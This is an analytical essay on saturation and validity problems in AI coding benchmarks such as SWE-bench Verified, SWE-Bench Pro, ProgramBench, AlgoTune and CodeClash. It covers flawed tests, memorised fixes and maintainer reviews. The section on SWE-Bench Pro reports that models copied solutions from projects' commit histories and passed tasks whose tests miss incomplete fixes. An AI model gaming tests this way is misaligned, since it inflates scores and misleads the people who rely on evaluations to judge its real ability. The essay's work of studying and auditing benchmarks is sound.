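AlgoTune, which Ori Press, Ofir Press and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tests whether language models can speed up numerical programs. Its list of tasks is fixed, but the score is the speed-up an agent achieves, so a later agent can aim higher. Cutting a program's running time from ten seconds to one, for example, is a speed-up of 10. There is still a ceiling, even if nobody knows where it is, because every calculation takes some minimum time. If scores levelled off, you couldn't tell from the scores alone whether the programs were nearly as fast as possible or the models had stopped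 improving. One large speed-up can also distort the average. If an agent makes one program 100 times faster and leaves nine others unchanged, the mean speed-up is 10.9, but if all ten originally took equally long, running the whole set would be only about 1.1 times faster.

In CodeClash, agents compete with each other towards a goal. The SWE-bench team describes it as a test of models as "goal (not task) oriented developers". A contest can keep separating the best agents for as long as one plays better than another, so it resists saturation better than a fixed set of tasks. But the standings are relative, so they would stay the same if every model improved by the same amount. Keeping an old agent in the contest as a fixed reference helps at first, but new agents will soon beat it almost every time. In the rating system used for chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score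 about 91%, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99%, which leaves little room to measure larger gaps. Organisers can get around this by also keeping agents of intermediate strength and adding up the gaps between them. This works as long as the game leaves room for better play and the agents' results against each other follow a reasonably consistent order.

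## What rising scores show about AI progress

In October 2023 the best AI system resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench. In April 2026 Press wrote on Hacker News that SWE-bench Verified was "now saturated at 93.9%", and congratulated Anthropic on the result. The two figures come from different sets of tasks and very different scaffolds, so the difference between them isn't a reliable measure of how much the models improved.

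| Date | Score | Tasks | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1.96% | SWE-bench | Claude 2, one attempt after a keyword search |
| May 2024 | 12.47% | SWE-bench | GPT-4 Turbo with SWE-agent |
| August 2024 | 33.2% | Verified | GPT-4o with an open scaffold, Agentless |
| Early 2025 | 62.3% | Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Early 2025 | 70.2% | Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a custom scaffold |
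| February 2026 | 80.9% | Verified | Best reported result |
| April 2026 | 93.9% | Verified | Anthropic's result, as cited by Press |

The switch to Verified explains only a little of the rise. It roughly doubled GPT-4o's score, and doubling the 2023 figure gives about 4%. Scaffolds explain more. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) note that GPT-4o scored 23% with SWE-agent, ten points less than with Agentless. When they ran DeepSeek's R1 model, it scored 33%, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. But on Verified alone, the best score rose by about 60 points in 20 months, far more than any of these differences. Models clearly became much better at passing the tests, though it is less clear what skills they needed to pass them.

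### Small fixes in familiar code

Most of the tasks are short. OpenAI's reviewers estimated how long each would take an experienced engineer who knew the codebase, and Brand and Denain compared the estimates with the size of the human fixes:

| Estimated time | Share of Verified | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
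| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | not given |

The estimates may be too low. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked engineers to do four tasks from the "under 15 minutes" group, and the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the whole table, but these times suggest that the estimate often holds only for someone who already knows where to look.

The team's filters favour small tasks. They keep pull requests that fix one isolated bug and include a test, but exclude most sprawling changes and vaguely worded requests. Any recent model has probably also been trained on the repositories, including the later fixes, because five projects supply over 80% of the tasks and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

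In June 2025 Brand and Denain wrote that saturation would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. That ability is narrower than software engineering, but still useful. The inference depends on the models working out the fixes rather than remembering them.

### Flawed tests and remembered fixes

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the tasks. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team checked every flaw the engineers reported.

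They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or 82 of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. A task from the code checker pylint asks for support for type hints in diagrams, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. A working solution that uses another name fails at once.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue didn't ask for. One SymPy pull request fixed three faults in a function that finds modular roots. The task describes one of them and the tests cover all three.
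- The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had struggled with, where faults should be most common. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500. That is still above Epoch AI's estimate of 5–10%. Brand and Denain based that estimate on a smaller review, in which they judged 14 of 40 unsolved tasks invalid.

If nobody could solve the 82 flawed tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. A model that scores 93.9% has passed about 470 tasks, including at least 50 or so of the flawed ones. A commenter replying to Press on Hacker News noticed much the same puzzle. Some of the missing details are guessable, and OpenAI concedes that a model might guess a name like `get_annotation` by intuition. The reviewers may also have been too strict. But OpenAI's more troubling explanation was that models had seen the answers.

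OpenAI had first noticed this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a Django parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes a remark that Django may have added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did add it in 4.1. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had gained in the previous six months.

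OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, human fix and tests, and up to 15 turns to draw memorized details out of the model being tested. A second model rated how much was revealed, and OpenAI also checked for cases where GPT-5 had supplied the answer itself. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their fixes.

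Some of these examples are stronger evidence of memorization than others. The fix Gemini reproduced, replacing `$` with `\Z` in a pattern for usernames, is one that many programmers would have written after reading the issue's title. Opus quoted a code comment word for word along with the lines below it, which is hard to explain except by memory. But OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recite, and a model that can recite a fix under questioning may not have relied on it when solving the task. The `edit_only` case is better evidence that a model relied on memory, because the knowledge appears while the model is working.

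In the Latent Space podcast episode *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, Olivia Watkins of OpenAI said it was quite possible that models had already reached the highest score achievable without contamination. The podcast's hosts said that SWE-bench's creators put the point of saturation higher, at 87–95%. OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. If it had, anyone could easily check these estimates by scoring models on only the sound tasks. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset.

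### Whether maintainers would accept the code

In March 2026 METR studied whether patches that pass the benchmark's tests would satisfy a project's maintainers. It recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in Verified, and had them review 296 AI-written patches as they would any pull request. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

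The maintainers who reviewed the patches didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one, and METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had merged all of them years before. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%, because its acceptance rate was half that of the human fixes.

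After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the benchmark's on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches had poor style or did not follow the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem.

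METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark's, but this result is uncertain. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only the leading models are included, and it reverses for scikit-learn. So there is good evidence that the benchmark overstated how much finished work these models could do, but little evidence that the overstatement was growing.

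The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after review. METR says it isn't claiming a basic limit on what agents can do, and it thinks better prompting could resolve many of the complaints.

The study also complicates OpenAI's finding. Maintainers would have accepted a patch for only 1 of 27 issues when METR showed them patches that had failed the tests. The sample is small, but it is a reminder that code rejected by a flawed test may still be bad, even if the test could also reject good code. For example, an agent may give its function the wrong name and also get the logic wrong.

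Newer models do better by this kind of standard. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, uses criteria that open-source maintainers wrote to judge whether code is fit to merge. A solution that misses an essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These percentages can't be compared with METR's, because FrontierCode's tasks are much larger. They do show that leading models can now meet demanding criteria on a good share of the work, though a much smaller share than the 94% that Verified might suggest.

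### Press's answer: build the next benchmark

In his April comment, Press accepted that Verified was saturated, but noted that anyone below 93.9% still had room to grow. He said SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Multimodal, which extend the format to other programming languages and to issues with images, were not yet saturated. He also said that "all benchmarks and benchmark paradigms eventually become saturated", which was why his team had built CodeClash and AlgoTune.

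The first reply objected that OpenAI had complained about tests that reject correct code and models that remember the answers, not about saturation, and that a new benchmark with the same faults would be no better. Another commenter reasonably said you can trust that a model scoring 90% is better than one scoring 40%, but not that 93% is better than 90%. Chance alone could explain the three-point difference, which has a standard error of about 1.8 points if the 500 tasks are treated as a random sample and the two results as independent.

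SWE-Bench Pro shows that a successor can repeat the faults of the benchmark it replaces. Another team built it with longer tasks from more varied projects, and OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as the replacement for Verified. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI audited it and withdrew the recommendation.

For that audit, an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and marked 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

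Some of the faults let an agent pass a task without finishing the work. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem the engineers chose most often was tests that miss incomplete fixes. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% must include at least 10 percentage points from broken ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories.

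Verified and Pro share a weakness because both reuse tests from pull requests. Building another benchmark the same way gives scores room to rise again but keeps that weakness. ProgramBench, AlgoTune and CodeClash avoid it by grading agents in other ways. So "build the next one" is a better reply to OpenAI than it first appears, as long as the next benchmark is graded differently.

### Near-zero launch scores and memorisation

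In a June post on X, Press (2026) responded to the claim that SWE-bench and ProgramBench are invalid because models have trained on the public answers. His first point was that scores start at about 0%, "showing models don't memorize answers". He listed cheating by post-training on the answers (deliberately tuning a model on them after its main training) as a separate point.

The argument is convincing for the models tested at launch. The human fixes in SWE-bench had been public for years by October 2023. If training on them were enough to solve the tasks, Claude 2 should have scored well above 1.96%.

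Suppose a task is fair, and a model has a chance *s* of working out the fix and a separate chance *m* of simply remembering it. Then:

chance of passing a fair task = *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*

This can be close to zero only if *s* and *m* both are, so a score near zero rules out much successful recall. But now take a flawed task, where the tests demand a detail that the issue doesn't give. The model has to write a working fix and also know the detail. If *d* is its chance of knowing the detail:

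chance of passing a flawed task = *s* × *d*

A model that can fix only 2% of bugs will score at most 2% on these tasks, even if it has memorized every detail. A later model that can fix 90% of them could score anywhere from 0% to 90%, depending on what it has memorized. We can learn almost nothing about *d* from the launch score, because the early model isn't capable enough to use what it has memorized. GPT-5.2 and `edit_only` are an example, since the parameter's name was useful only to a model that could write the rest of the code.

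Later models may also have memorised more. They are trained on newer data, which can include the benchmark and years of discussion about it, without anybody intending to cheat. Ganhotra found that the companies now acknowledge this in their announcements. OpenAI attached a note about evidence of memorisation to GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it said that its memorisation checks had flagged some problems in Verified, Pro and Multilingual. Press had named Multilingual as still unsaturated.

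Press's argument needs more care with ProgramBench, because its near-zero score at launch was a resolve rate, which counts only programs that pass every test. A model could remember large parts of many programs, pass a good share of the tests, and still have a resolve rate of zero. But recalling a whole program is much harder than recalling a five-line fix. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised version of the benchmark with 50 tasks, argues that a model that has read a program's code can't necessarily reconstruct it from the program's behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B often fails to answer that B is A. This is a plausible reason to expect less contamination in ProgramBench than in Verified, but only while models remain bad at this kind of recall.

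A better test would compare the same model's scores on old tasks and on equally difficult ones created after its training ended. If it scored much higher on the old tasks, memorization would be the likely reason. Launch scores can't provide this comparison because they come from earlier models, not the ones later suspected of memorizing the tasks.

### Time horizons and what is left to measure

METR mainly measures progress by an AI agent's time horizon rather than its resolve rate. METR times skilled people on tasks of many lengths, runs agents on the same tasks, and sets the horizon at the task length where an agent succeeds half the time. In November 2026, METR reported that horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). The horizon was about an hour in March 2025,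 and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

These figures help explain what happened to Verified. About nine-tenths of its tasks should take an engineer less than an hour. When the best horizon was about an hour, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 62–70% of the tasks, roughly what one would expect. Once horizons reached many hours, nearly all the tasks were short by comparison, so a score in the nineties couldn't distinguish a five-hour horizon from a 27-hour one. The time horizon keeps rising after the resolve rate nears 100%, and hours of human work are easier to interpret than a percentage of a particular set of bugs.

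But METR, like Press, needs harder tasks as models improve. It can't reliably measure time horizons beyond the length of its longest tasks, so somebody has to keep writing longer ones and paying people to do them. By early 2026, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), models such as Claude Opus 4.6 could reliably do all but perhaps a dozen of METR's tasks, so METR's later figures depend on new ones.

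In October 2026 Press posted that human tasks are now too easy to use as benchmarks in many domains. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) made a similar point that May. Older benchmarks used text-only tasks that were easy to grade, took an expert a few hours, and were done better by experts than by AI. Epoch AI thinks new benchmarks must give up at least one of these features. ProgramBench uses longer tasks, such as rebuilding SQLite, which few people could do in a few hours. AlgoTune doesn't need experts to outperform AI, because an agent can keep gaining credit after it has beaten every human programmer.

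All of Press's coding benchmarks have kept automatic grading. This feature is the one most closely connected with his other October remark, that the gap between what agents can do and what people need has become harder to formalise. Mia Glaese of OpenAI gave Latent Space examples of those needs, such as code that is easy to maintain and solutions that suit how a particular team likes to work. People can judge such things for a benchmark, but their judgements are noisy. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human fixes that their own projects had already merged.
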